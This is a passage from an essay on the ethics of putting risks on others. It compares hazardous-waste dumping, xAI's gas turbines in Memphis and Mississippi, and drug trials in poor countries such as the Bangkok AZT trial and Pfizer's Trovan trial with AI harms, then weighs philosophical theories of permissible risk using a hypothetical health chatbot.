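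The lower figure is still useful when a poor country decides how to spend its own health budget. Its health ministry shouldn't spend $10 million on a filter that saves one life if malaria prevention could save a life for about $5,000, because the same money would save about 2,000 people. The ministry is choosing between ways of protecting its own citizens, whereas a foreign company that uses the lower figure to choose a dump is deciding whom to harm for its own benefit. If the company wants to rely on what residents would accept, it has to ask them and pay them.

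The memo also claimed that moral objections to moving pollution could be used against almost any proposal for freer trade. Some could, such as a general complaint that poor people have few alternatives. But an objection to harming people who weren't asked and get nothing doesn't apply to most trade in shirts or coffee.

### Asking governments first

The Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste that countries adopted in 1989, tried to stop another Koko by requiring prior informed consent. The procedure works like this:

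1. The exporting country notifies the importing country, and any country on the way, in writing. The notice describes the waste and how someone will dispose of it.
2. The importing government agrees, refuses, sets conditions or asks for more information.
3. The exporting country must hold the shipment until it has written consent and confirmation of a contract for environmentally sound disposal.
4. The disposal company confirms that it has received the waste, and later that it has disposed of it.

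If an importing government doesn't answer, it has not agreed to the shipment. If the contract falls through and nobody can arrange another safe way to dispose of the waste, the exporting country has to make sure the waste is returned.

A government can consent to a dump without the consent of the people who live beside it. North Carolina's government chose Warren County for a hazardous waste dump, and a national government can sacrifice a village in the same way. A ministry may also consent without the laboratories to check what is in a drum, or because it badly needs the fee.

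Many poor countries therefore wanted a ban. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment that prohibits exports of hazardous waste from OECD and EU members and Liechtenstein to all other countries, even for recycling. It did not come into force until December 2019. The ban applies even if the receiving country consents on good terms. This protects people whose governments would agree to imports too easily, but it also prevents a well-run recycling plant in a poorer country from accepting waste it could process safely.

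The ban also has gaps. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, and the United States never ratified even the original convention. It doesn't cover waste that one poor country sends to another. Exporters can label broken computers as second-hand goods, and an old ship may sail to a scrapyard without anyone declaring it waste.

Cheaper disposal abroad can also lead companies to break the rules. In 2006 a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura tried to unload toxic waste in Amsterdam, but took it back on board when the treatment company raised its price. A contractor in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, accepted the waste for far less and dumped it around the city. Tens of thousands of people sought medical help, and the authorities blamed the waste for at least 15 deaths. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious illness. A Dutch court fined the company €1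 million for its part in the illegal export. The European Union already banned such exports, so the failure was in enforcement.

### The turbines that power Grok

AI also creates ordinary pollution, including in Memphis, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains Grok at its data centres. In its 1987 study, the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice counted 173 uncontrolled toxic waste sites in the Memphis area, more than in any other city on its list of places where Black residents were heavily over-represented.

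The company brought in its own gas turbines because the electricity grid couldn't supply enough power quickly enough. It asked for a permit for 15 turbines at its first Memphis site, but opponents who hired a plane saw up to 35, according to Fortune (2025). Critics said nobody had told the community. The health department received 1,700 public comments, then approved the 15 turbines in July 2025. Tri-State Defender reports that the opponents lost an appeal 6–1 in December, after a seven-hour hearing.

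xAI's side of the argument, in a statement quoted by WREG, was that its emission controls would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. The opponents' lawyers, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), replied that the Memphis area already failed national smog standards and that cancer risk in South Memphis was four times the national average. Both could be true, since a relatively clean plant still adds to the pollution in a dirty place.

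xAI put the main power plant for its second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney writes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the plant burns gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers didn't need air permits if they stayed for less than a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency rejected that kind of exemption in January 2026. Simon (2026) reports in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* that more than a dozen turbines without permits were still running nearly two weeks later. The only public hearing was in February, months after xAI had started installing the turbines.

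In April the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports the NAACP's claim that at least 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. This is one side's estimate of potential emissions, and it doesn't include how many people they would make ill. By July regulators had counted 69 turbines, more than twice as many as xAI had acknowledged.

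The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused, and on 30 October it also rejected xAI's argument that its turbines were exempt from permits. By then the company had agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines. Campbell (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* that the removal would take a year. In November Mississippi upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* notes that the regulator was reviewing its own earlier decision.

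The company had a strong financial reason not to wait. Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power. The 27 turbines in the lawsuit could generate 495 megawatts, enough for roughly $5 billion to $6 billion in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, so if a court counted each turbine as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, the fine would be about $1.2 billion. Revenue isn't profit, but a company in this position could easily decide to run the turbines before the dispute over permits was settled.

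Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. The figure leaves out people on the Mississippi side, where the turbines are. Taylor Logsdon, who lives on that side, bought her house in Southaven for $79,000 about 11 years earlier. She told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doesn't think the family can afford to move. She clearly lived there before the turbines came, but if the plant lowers the value of her house, the next family to buy it may be poorer, as Been's argument implies.

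### What carries over to AI

The unequal distribution of risk is the closest parallel between hazardous waste and AI. The gaps in who lives near waste sites resemble the gaps in how safe AI models are across languages. In both fields, the size of the gap depends on how researchers define the groups. Waste studies can use ZIP codes or circles drawn around each site, and AI studies can group results by language or by script.

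An AI developer can also value harm by income, as Summers's memo did, simply by ranking risks according to what they might cost the company. Courts in many countries base compensation for a death partly on lost earnings. A developer that expects to pay $5 million for a death in one country and $50,000 for a death in another has a hundred times less financial reason to prevent the second.

In both hazardous waste and AI, it matters whether the people exposed to a risk can take part in the decision, and when. Chatham County's residents stopped a landfill because they could put pressure on someone whose agreement the state needed. Southaven's residents got a hearing when the turbines were already running, and people exposed to an AI model usually get no hearing at all.

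Harms also build up. Suppose a regulator approves any new plant that adds less than a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death for its neighbours. Twenty such plants in one place could add up to nearly 1 in 5,000, about twice HSE's limit for the public, even if each complied with the rule. Bullard and colleagues want permits to account for all the pollution people already face. Limits on marginal risk in AI have the same weakness. A person might face a chatbot with weak safeguards in their language, a mistranslation at their clinic and a scam written by a third system, and no single company would see the total.

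However, most AI harm has no fixed site, so researchers cannot identify the people exposed by drawing a three-kilometre circle around it. Those people may never learn that they were exposed. No single host government can refuse a permit, and customs officers have no ship to stop. Basel's rule that an exporter must take waste back also cannot work once a developer has published a model that anyone can copy.

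AI harm is in some ways easier to fix than harm from hazardous waste. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for everyone within a day, whereas Warren County waited two decades for a cleanup. The contaminated soil also had to go somewhere, so protecting Chatham County meant exposing another place, but making a chatbot safer in Yoruba doesn't make it more dangerous in English. An unequal distribution of AI risk is therefore harder to excuse on the grounds that somebody has to bear it.

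Data centres and their power plants are the exception, because they stand in particular places and need local permission. Residents can fight them with the tools environmental justice campaigners have used for decades, and in November 2026 American voters rejected them in nearly every local ballot on the subject. A town that keeps out a data centre avoids its noise and exhaust, but a model trained elsewhere can still harm its residents.

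## Drug trials moved to poorer countries

Unlike a landfill, which offers its neighbours little in return for the danger, a clinical trial can give participants care they couldn't otherwise get, and researchers can ask for their consent first. Trials in poor countries are therefore a closer comparison than toxic waste for AI products that people want to use. Because participants can benefit and agree, it is also harder to tell a fair offer from exploitation.

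### Why sponsors went abroad

A trial's sponsor, the company or public body that pays for it, can save a lot of money by moving it to a poorer country. Marouf and Esplin (2015), in *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials*, put the saving at up to 90%. Recruitment is often faster too, so a successful drug can go on sale sooner. Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares (2017), in *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries*, note that these countries have many patients who have never had treatment and are easier to recruit. Local ethics committees, which review a trial's plans before it starts, may also be less strict.

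Some researchers have better reasons to go abroad. They have to test a malaria drug where people have malaria. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of International Clinical Trials* reports a survey in which 73% of American researchers said a wish to address global health inequalities had led them to work in developing countries. But 40% said their funders' priorities didn't match those of the host country.

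Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) reports that 80% of the successful applications to sell a drug in the United States in 2008 included some data from foreign trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected only 0.7% of foreign trial sites and 1.2% of American ones that year. Most foreign sites were in Western Europe, but their number was growing fastest in developing countries.

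Since then, China has overtaken the United States in the number of new trials registered each year. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but hosts only a few per cent of trials. Too few trials can also be a problem, because doctors then have to guess how a drug will work in their own patients. Marouf and Esplin report that the number of trials in India fell by 93% after the government acted to prevent unnecessary deaths. They think sponsors moved to other poor countries with weak rules.

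### The HIV trials

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France found that the drug zidovudine, or AZT, cut the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby by two-thirds. Women took it five times a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it for six weeks. The treatment cost about $800 and became standard in the United States, but most developing countries couldn't afford it or lacked the clinics to provide it. Experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended testing a simpler course against a placebo, according to *Ethics in international health research*.

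Public Citizen counted 16 trials in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In 15 of them, some or all of the women in the comparison groups got no HIV drugs. The US government funded nine of those 15 trials.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a placebo-controlled trial of AZT in Bangkok with Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University. It enrolled 397 women, who all gave written consent. Half took AZT tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, a course that cost $50, and half took a placebo. All of them received infant formula, because breastfeeding can also pass on HIV. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* reports that 17 babies in the AZT group and 35 in the placebo group had HIV. The estimated risk of transmission was 9.2% with AZT and 18.6% with the placebo.

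In September 1997, before those results were known, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the consumer group Public Citizen, condemned the 15 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* summarises their view that the US government was funding unethical experiments and had largely ignored safer ways to do the research. Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one, so that every woman would get some treatment.

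The journal's executive editor, Marcia Angell, agreed. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, she started from the principle that a trial is ethical only if there is no good reason to think one group will get better treatment than the other. Researchers call this equipoise. Once an effective treatment exists, she argued, the comparison group must receive it, because researchers are responsible for everyone they enrol. She thought consent was not enough protection, since researchers know much more than their subjects and have authority over them.

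Angell compared the HIV trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers followed 412 poor Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972. The researchers withheld penicillin long after doctors knew it worked, and their defenders said the men probably wouldn't have been treated anyway. She thought defenders of the HIV trials were making the same excuse.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and CDC, rejected the comparison in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that a trial has to look for treatments that could realistically help the population being studied. The long course was too expensive for these countries, and nobody had shown that it worked under local conditions. A placebo group would give a definite answer about whether the short course was safe and better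 than the existing care, usually no treatment, that women were getting.

The comparison with Tuskegee is unfair in one important way, because the Tuskegee researchers deceived their subjects, while the women in Bangkok had agreed in writing to join a trial with a placebo. But defenders of both studies argued that the subjects would have gone untreated anyway, and the difference in consent is not a good enough answer to that argument.

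### Why a placebo trial is smaller

*Ethical Issues in International Research*, another chapter from the bioethics commission, lists the defenders' arguments, including that a placebo trial needs fewer people and finishes sooner. A standard formula shows why. If p₁ and p₂ are the infection rates in two groups, the number of women needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

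n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The CDC expected 24% of babies to catch HIV without treatment and hoped the short course would cut that to 12%. A trial needs about 160 women per group to detect that difference. If the long course cut the rate to 8%, a trial would need about 880 women per group to distinguish it from the short course, because the rates would differ by only four percentage points.

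Elsewhere in Thailand, Marc Lallemant ran a trial like the one the critics wanted. NIH funded it and, according to Angell, had pressed him to include a placebo group. The trial enrolled more than 1,400 women and compared longer and shorter courses of AZT. The researchers stopped the shortest course early, after finding that 10.5% of babies in that group had HIV, compared with 4.1% in the group given the longest course. The final results came out in 2000, two years after those from Bangkok. The trial showed that researchers could learn a great deal without leaving anyone untreated, as the critics had argued, though it took more women and more time, as the defenders had said it would.

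The placebo group also kept researchers from overestimating the drug's effect. In earlier years, 24.2% of babies born to untreated mothers at the same hospitals had caught HIV. The rate in the placebo group was 18.6%, and CDC couldn't explain why it was lower. Even a useless drug would have seemed to prevent nearly a quarter of infections if researchers had given it to everyone and compared the results with the earlier rate.

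### The best care anywhere or the care nearby

Whether the trial harmed the women in the placebo group and their babies depends on what the trial is compared with. The next table applies the reductions found in the trials to the 35 infections in that group, assuming the long course would have worked as well in Bangkok as in the United States and France.

| Baseline | Expected infections | Extra infections in the placebo group |
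|---|---|---|
| No treatment, the usual local care | 35 | 0 |
| Short course | 17 | 18 |
| Long course, the best care anywhere | 12 | 23 |

Researchers didn't yet know that the short course worked, so the dispute was over whether to compare the trial with the first row or the last. The trial harmed nobody compared with local care, but about 23 babies caught HIV who could have avoided it with the best care available anywhere.

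Cost is a weaker defence of the trial than it first appears. Giving the long course to all of the roughly 20,000 women with HIV who gave birth in Thailand each year would have cost about $16 million a year, compared with $1 million for the short course. A health ministry had good reason to care about that difference, but treating the 199 women in the placebo group would have cost the trial's sponsors about $160,000, which CDC could surely have afforded. The sponsors withheld the drug because they wanted an untreated group, so the case for the trial depends on how valuable that group was to the research.

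If every woman with HIV in Thailand had received the short course and formula, about 1,900 fewer babies a year would have caught the virus. That is 23 babies every four or five days, so even a month's delay in finding a cheap treatment could have led to far more infections than the trial did. Angell would say that ethical codes are meant to guard against exactly this temptation to use some people as a means of helping others. The calculation also assumes that governments would have acted on the results immediately.

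AIDS activists were divided too. Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* defended the placebo and expected the results to save millions of lives. After the Bangkok results, CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered everyone AZT. But Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Detailing Unethical Nevirapine (Viramune) Trials*, complained that researchers in Uganda kept enrolling women for 14 months after the Bangkok results without giving them drugs during pregnancy.

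The Bangkok trial was meant to find a treatment that Thailand needed and could afford. A local baseline is harder to defend when the results are mainly for patients elsewhere. In 2001, a US company planned to test Surfaxin, a drug for premature babies with breathing trouble, in four Latin American countries. Half the babies would have received a placebo, although similar drugs already on sale in the United States cut deaths by about a third. In the company's planned European trial, every baby would have received an effective drug. After Public Citizen protested, the company agreed to treat all the babies in Latin America as well.

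AI developers choose a similar baseline when they judge a model by its marginal risk. Both baselines take the existing situation for granted, although drug companies' prices had helped keep AZT out of reach and developers' own releases help set the existing level of risk from AI. The drug trials are easier to defend in one respect, because the placebo did not increase the babies' existing risk of infection, while a model with a small marginal risk still adds some danger for people who never agreed to it.

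### Trovan in Kano

In 1996, Nigeria had its worst meningitis epidemic on record. The American drug company Pfizer says the epidemic affected more than 100,000 people and killed at least 12,000 in six months. Pfizer was developing an antibiotic called Trovan, which it had already tested on thousands of adults, and it sent a team to the Infectious Disease Hospital in the northern city of Kano.

The team enrolled about 200 sick children and gave half of them Trovan and half ceftriaxone, an approved antibiotic. Lenzer (2011), in *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial*, reports that five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group, and that Pfizer hadn't reported what happened to ten others. According to an appeal ruling quoted by Courthouse News, the families said that the trial also left many children blind, deaf, paralysed or brain-damaged, and that the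 team left after about two weeks without providing follow-up care.

Meningitis can itself cause all of these injuries. SOMO's *Pfizer should make ethics a priority* criticizes the company but accepts that nobody has proved a direct link between the trial and the harm. Pfizer says that Trovan saved lives and worked at least as well as the best treatment at the hospital, but the trial was too small to show this. With 100 children in each group, five deaths on Trovan and six in the other group are compatible with a death rate anywhere from about seven percentage points lower on Trovan to five points higher.

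The comparison may also have been unfair. In 2007, Pfizer acknowledged giving some of the children only a third of the recommended dose of ceftriaxone, saying the injections were too painful. The lower dose could have made ceftriaxone look less effective than it is, and if it was too weak, it put those children in danger. The US regulator severely restricted Trovan in 1999 because it could cause fatal liver damage, and Europe withdrew the drug's licence in 2001.

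Everyone agreed that the parents had to consent, but Pfizer and the families disagreed about whether they had. Pfizer says that a local nurse obtained consent verbally. The families said nobody explained that the drug was experimental or that the charity Doctors Without Borders was offering free, effective treatment at the same hospital. In *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials*, the charity later criticised Pfizer for testing a new drug when proven ones were available. The lack of signed consent forms made the dispute much harder to settle, though a signature would not have proved that the parents understood their options.

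The two sides also disagreed about official approval. According to a briefing by the law firm Weil (2009), Pfizer obtained a letter from the Nigerian government and the hospital, then permission from the FDA to use the drug in Kano. But a panel of Nigerian medical experts concluded that the company never had the government's authorisation. Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial* reports that the panel's findings stayed unpublished for five years. Nigeria's government, which should have protected the children, was a military dictatorship at the time of the trial, and the government that followed kept the evidence from their parents.

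The families sued in New York in 2001. In 2009, an appeals court allowed their case to go ahead, and Pfizer asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009) argued that the families hadn't claimed that Nigeria's government knew of any failure to obtain consent, and that American courts therefore had no jurisdiction over a private company's conduct there. The Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

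Nigeria's federal government and Kano State sued Pfizer for a total of $8.5 billion, according to JURIST's *Pfizer reaches settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009). Kano settled in 2009 for up to $75 million, and Pfizer denied any wrongdoing. Up to $35 million was for participants, $30 million was for health projects and $10 million was for the state's legal costs. The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, 15 years after their children died. More than 500 people filed claims, though the trial had about 200 participants, so claimants had to take DNA tests. Lenzer reports that some families dropped out because they feared the test was another secret experiment.

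The trial may also have harmed people who had nothing to do with it. In 2003, Kano suspended polio vaccination for nearly a year, and the virus spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. Many observers think anger over Trovan was one of several causes of the rumours about the vaccine.

### What the rules require now

The World Medical Association first adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, doctors' main international code for research, in 1964. The 2024 version requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. If a proven treatment exists, they can use a placebo only for compelling scientific reasons and only if participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is serious and irreversible, so this seems to rule out another Bangkok trial. But the text still doesn't specify whether "best proven" means the best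 in the world or the best available locally.

The 2024 version also covers several of the failures alleged in Kano. Ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country must approve a trial, and researchers must involve the community before, during and after it. These principles still apply in an emergency. But the Declaration is not law, so a company that ignores it faces a penalty only if a government or regulator has adopted the same rule.

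In 2008, the FDA stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration of Helsinki. The Hastings Center's *Research in Resource-Poor Countries* explains that a company submitting foreign results must instead follow "good clinical practice" and allow inspections. Good clinical practice requires consent and ethics review, but doesn't oblige the company to provide the drug after the trial. Under a separate guideline that the United States supports, a placebo is "generally inappropriate" if an available treatment would prevent serious harm, though both "generally" and "available" are open to interpretation.

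Ethics review also has gaps. Marouf and Esplin cite an estimate that nearly half of the trials in developing countries never go before an ethics committee. Where committees exist, they may lack trained staff or hesitate to turn away a rich partner. American committees can fail too. In 2009, government investigators invented a company with a risky medical device and asked three committees to approve a trial. One approved it without checking that the company existed. Even a careful committee may accept a local baseline, as committees in Thailand and at CDC did when they approved the Bangkok trial.

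Marouf and Esplin propose a middle position in which sponsors would have to give the comparison group any drug on WHO's list of essential medicines, even if the host country couldn't afford it. The rule is clear and would cost a sponsor little. It wouldn't have helped the women in Bangkok, because the list included no HIV drugs in the 1990s. They therefore also propose banning placebos for treatable illnesses that can kill.

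### Access after the trial and "fair benefits"

People who take the risk of a trial may never be able to afford the drug it produces. In 1993, CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations, advised sponsors to agree in advance to make a successful product "reasonably available" in the host community. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange continued treatment for participants who still need it, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

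These rules help only if the drug works. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission estimated that about a quarter of drugs tested in people complete the last stage before approval, so most communities that host early trials would get nothing. At a conference in 2001, a group of researchers and ethicists proposed "fair benefits" instead. The host community would negotiate a package that could include health services, training or a share of the profits. Fairness would depend on how much the community gains in total, whether or not it gets the drug.

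Negotiation respects people's own priorities, but a community without a clinic may accept a very poor offer. The philosopher Alex John London complains that debates about research abroad have neglected this background injustice. Poor countries can also refuse. In 2005, Cambodia and Cameroon suspended trials of the drug tenofovir for preventing HIV in sex workers, after failing to agree with sponsors on care for women who became infected. Later trials showed that tenofovir helps prevent HIV. The governments' demand was reasonable, but the suspensions may have delayed a drug that sex workers in both countries needed.

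Critics call it ethics dumping when rich countries send research abroad to avoid their own ethical standards. Novoa-Heckel and colleagues quote the European Commission's definition, which covers any research practice that Europe would reject on ethical grounds. By that definition, the Bangkok trial was ethics dumping, because no European committee would have allowed the placebo. But unlike a European woman in the same position, a Thai woman in the placebo group would not have lost treatment she could otherwise get. Applying the definition therefore means accepting, without argument, the critics' view that the trial should be judged against the care available in rich countries. The definition fits the Kano families' allegation better, because enrolling children without their parents' informed consent would be wrong in any country.

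### An AI trial in Nairobi

AI developers now test health products in Africa too. In early 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied AI Consult, a tool that read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at red warnings, but they made the final decision. The study covered 39,849 visits across 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't.

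Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At that rate, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year across Penda's clinics, but errors would remain in roughly 115,000. The study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later felt better. Staff from OpenAI and Penda, which both had an interest in a good result, helped write the study.

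Testing an AI tool in a clinic is much closer to a drug trial than most uses of AI are. The clinic knows who its patients are, and staff can explain the tool and offer anyone who objects a visit without it. Researchers can watch for harm and stop early, as the CDC did with the placebo in Côte d'Ivoire. The patients exposed to the tool's mistakes are also the ones most likely to benefit from its advice.

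The dispute over baselines also applies here. The comparison group got Penda's normal care, so its patients lost nothing they would otherwise have had. If a second study withheld the tool from some clinicians, critics could ask why, now that it had reduced errors. Nobody yet knows whether the tool makes patients healthier, and that would be a better justification than that the tool would not otherwise have been available. Testing an outdated model in Nairobi while selling a safer one in London would be much closer to the Surfaxin plan.

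Access after the trial is harder to guarantee for software than for a drug. A pill keeps the same ingredients, but a developer can change the model behind a tool, raise its price or withdraw it. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A newer model might improve the tool, but a clinic couldn't assume that the original findings still applied. Any promise of continued access would therefore need to cover repeat testing as well as the price.

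The comparison fails when the harm reaches people outside the clinic. If the tool led clinicians to prescribe too many antibiotics, drug-resistant infections could spread to people who were never patients there. Nobody can ask the future victims of an AI-written scam for consent either, or let them withdraw, because nobody knows who they will be. A drug trial also exposes a few hundred or a few thousand people before a company can sell the drug widely, whereas an AI developer can release a general-purpose model to hundreds of millions of people at once, with no protocol for who should count the injuries or when to stop.

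## When it is permissible to put others at risk

Suppose a health chatbot serves a million people in a city with few doctors. It tells them when an infection needs treatment, and so prevents 100 deaths a year. It also leads them to take more antibiotics, which helps resistant bacteria develop. The bacteria spread to the surrounding villages, where they kill ten more people each year. The million villagers can't use the chatbot because their phone coverage is too poor, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk. The developer has already done all it can to prevent unnecessary antibiotic use, so it can only keep the chatbot running or switch it off.

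The chatbot lowers each city user's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and raises each villager's by 1 in 100,000. The villagers' extra risk is a tenth of the upper limit that HSE, the British regulator, sets for the public, so HSE might tolerate it. But in HSE's terms, people tolerate a risk to gain some benefit, and the villagers get none. Real cases are rarely this simple, but Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that many do involve one group that gains on balance and another that loses.

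### Adding up the lives

Under cost-benefit analysis, a risk is permissible if everyone's gains add up to more than everyone's losses. The chatbot saves 90 lives a year on balance, so by this standard the developer should keep it running. The same would be true if the chatbot killed 99 villagers.

This approach counts every life equally, and anyone who rejects it must justify the 100 deaths in the city to the victims' families. It works best when many people are involved. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance evens out over so many journeys, so making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save lives.

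The main difficulty is that the people who lose are not the people who gain. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. The neighbours' risks add up to ten expected deaths, so cost-benefit analysis favours sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman, out of fairness to him. Refusing would lead to about nine more deaths on average, so many people would disagree. But even they would probably think that the repairman has a complaint, which the calculation leaves out.

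### Asking for consent

If people may put others at risk only when those others agree, the developer has to switch the chatbot off, because any one villager can veto it. Even if each villager had a 99.999% chance of agreeing, the chance that all million would agree would be about 1 in 22,000.

Giving everyone exposed to a risk a veto would forbid almost everything else too. Hansson points out that anyone in a town could stop everyone else from driving, and that his neighbours could stop him from heating his house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". The rule also favours whatever is already happening. Switching off the chatbot would leave 100 people in the city to die each year, but the rule gives them no veto over that decision.

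Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. The economist John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone. In the chatbot case, each would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 200,000 chance of being killed, so they would choose to run it. John Rawls assumed they would have no idea of the probabilities, and argued that they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. He was writing about the design of a whole society, but if people reasoned the same way about a single product like the chatbot, and the villagers were the poorest group, they would probably reject it.

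Hypothetical consent therefore gives different answers depending on how the imaginary people handle uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also expresses doubt that the exercise helps with real risks, because real people already know their place in society. People exposed to a risk could also object that they never actually agreed to it.

### Rights against risk

Most people believe they have a right not to be killed, even if killing them would save others. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive, because every driver has some chance of killing someone.

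*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways to avoid paralysis. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, and the other is to allow some risks as long as the victims are compensated. The paper finds serious practical problems with both. Nozick had already noticed that a threshold fits badly with the usual view of rights, on which stealing even a pin is a violation. A rights theorist therefore needs something other than rights to decide whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 is too much for the villagers.

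The philosopher John Oberdiek tries to explain how a risk can wrong someone who never gets hurt. He compares imposing a risk to setting traps around a person. Even if she never steps in one, she has fewer safe places to walk, and so less control over her life. On this view the chatbot affects all million villagers, because resistant bacteria make childbirth or a minor operation less safe for each of them.

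Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubts that lost options are the real problem. Workmen who dig up a pavement also limit where people can walk, but they do so without violating anyone's rights if the holes are easy to see and well fenced. Steigleder thinks the danger of harm is what matters. A man who aims a pistol at someone and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded does wrong even if it turns out to be empty.

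Steigleder thinks people may generally impose a risk if banning it would restrict their freedom too much. This covers mild or fully repairable harm, such as a coffee stain on a borrowed book that the reader can replace. It also covers serious dangers that a person can control well enough that they normally don't lead to harm, as a careful driver can. Any other risk to people's well-being needs a special justification, and there are three kinds:

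- The people exposed have given informed and voluntary consent.
- In an emergency, the risk protects someone's more important rights.
- The risk is part of a lasting social practice that leaves each exposed person better protected overall, and society helps anyone it harms.

The chatbot needs such a justification because nobody can control the bacteria. The villagers haven't consented, and they aren't better protected overall. Steigleder's emergency exception doesn't apply either, because it doesn't cover permanent arrangements that endanger some people to help others. On this account, the developer must switch the chatbot off.

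However, careful driving also predictably kills people once millions of people do it, and Steigleder admits that the driving example is controversial. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests a possible answer by distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A careful driver hits a pedestrian only if something goes wrong, whereas the chatbot could kill villagers while working normally. But a simpler answer may be that driving is acceptable because nearly everyone benefits from it, which is much closer to Steigleder's exception for social practices.

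### Comparing one person's complaint with another's

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any rule that would allow it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and nobody can add complaints together. Endörfer gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

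Contractualists disagree about when to compare complaints. Johann Frick and others compare them before anyone knows who will be harmed, a view called ex ante contractualism. Each villager can complain about an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death. But if the developer switches the chatbot off, each person in the city can complain about losing ten times as much protection. The villagers' complaint is weaker, so on this view the developer may keep the chatbot running.

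Ex post contractualists consider the expected result. Some villagers will almost certainly die, and it doesn't matter that nobody can name them yet. Their complaint is about death, not a small chance of it. But people in the city will also die if the chatbot is off, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon would break the tie by saving the greater number, because otherwise the extra lives would count for nothing. Not all contractualists accept this, but for those who do, running the chatbot is permissible on this view too.

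The two views conflict when the benefit is smaller. Suppose the chatbot saves no lives but spares each user ten hours a year in waiting rooms. Many people would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death to save ten hours, so ex ante contractualism could still allow the chatbot. Ex post contractualism would forbid it, because ten hours of waiting is a far smaller burden than death.

Both views have awkward results. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that the ex ante view gives moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identity. If a genetic test could show which ten villagers would die, for example, each of them could complain of certain death. The ex ante view would then forbid the chatbot it had previously allowed, even though the same ten people would die with or without the test. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have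 to live with.

The ex post view can be extremely strict. It would forbid air travel if falling debris were likely to kill even one person on the ground who never flies. Endörfer defends some of this strictness, suggesting that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over houses, and that builders should get permits only if they take enough precautions that nobody expects a worker to die.

### A fair exchange of risks

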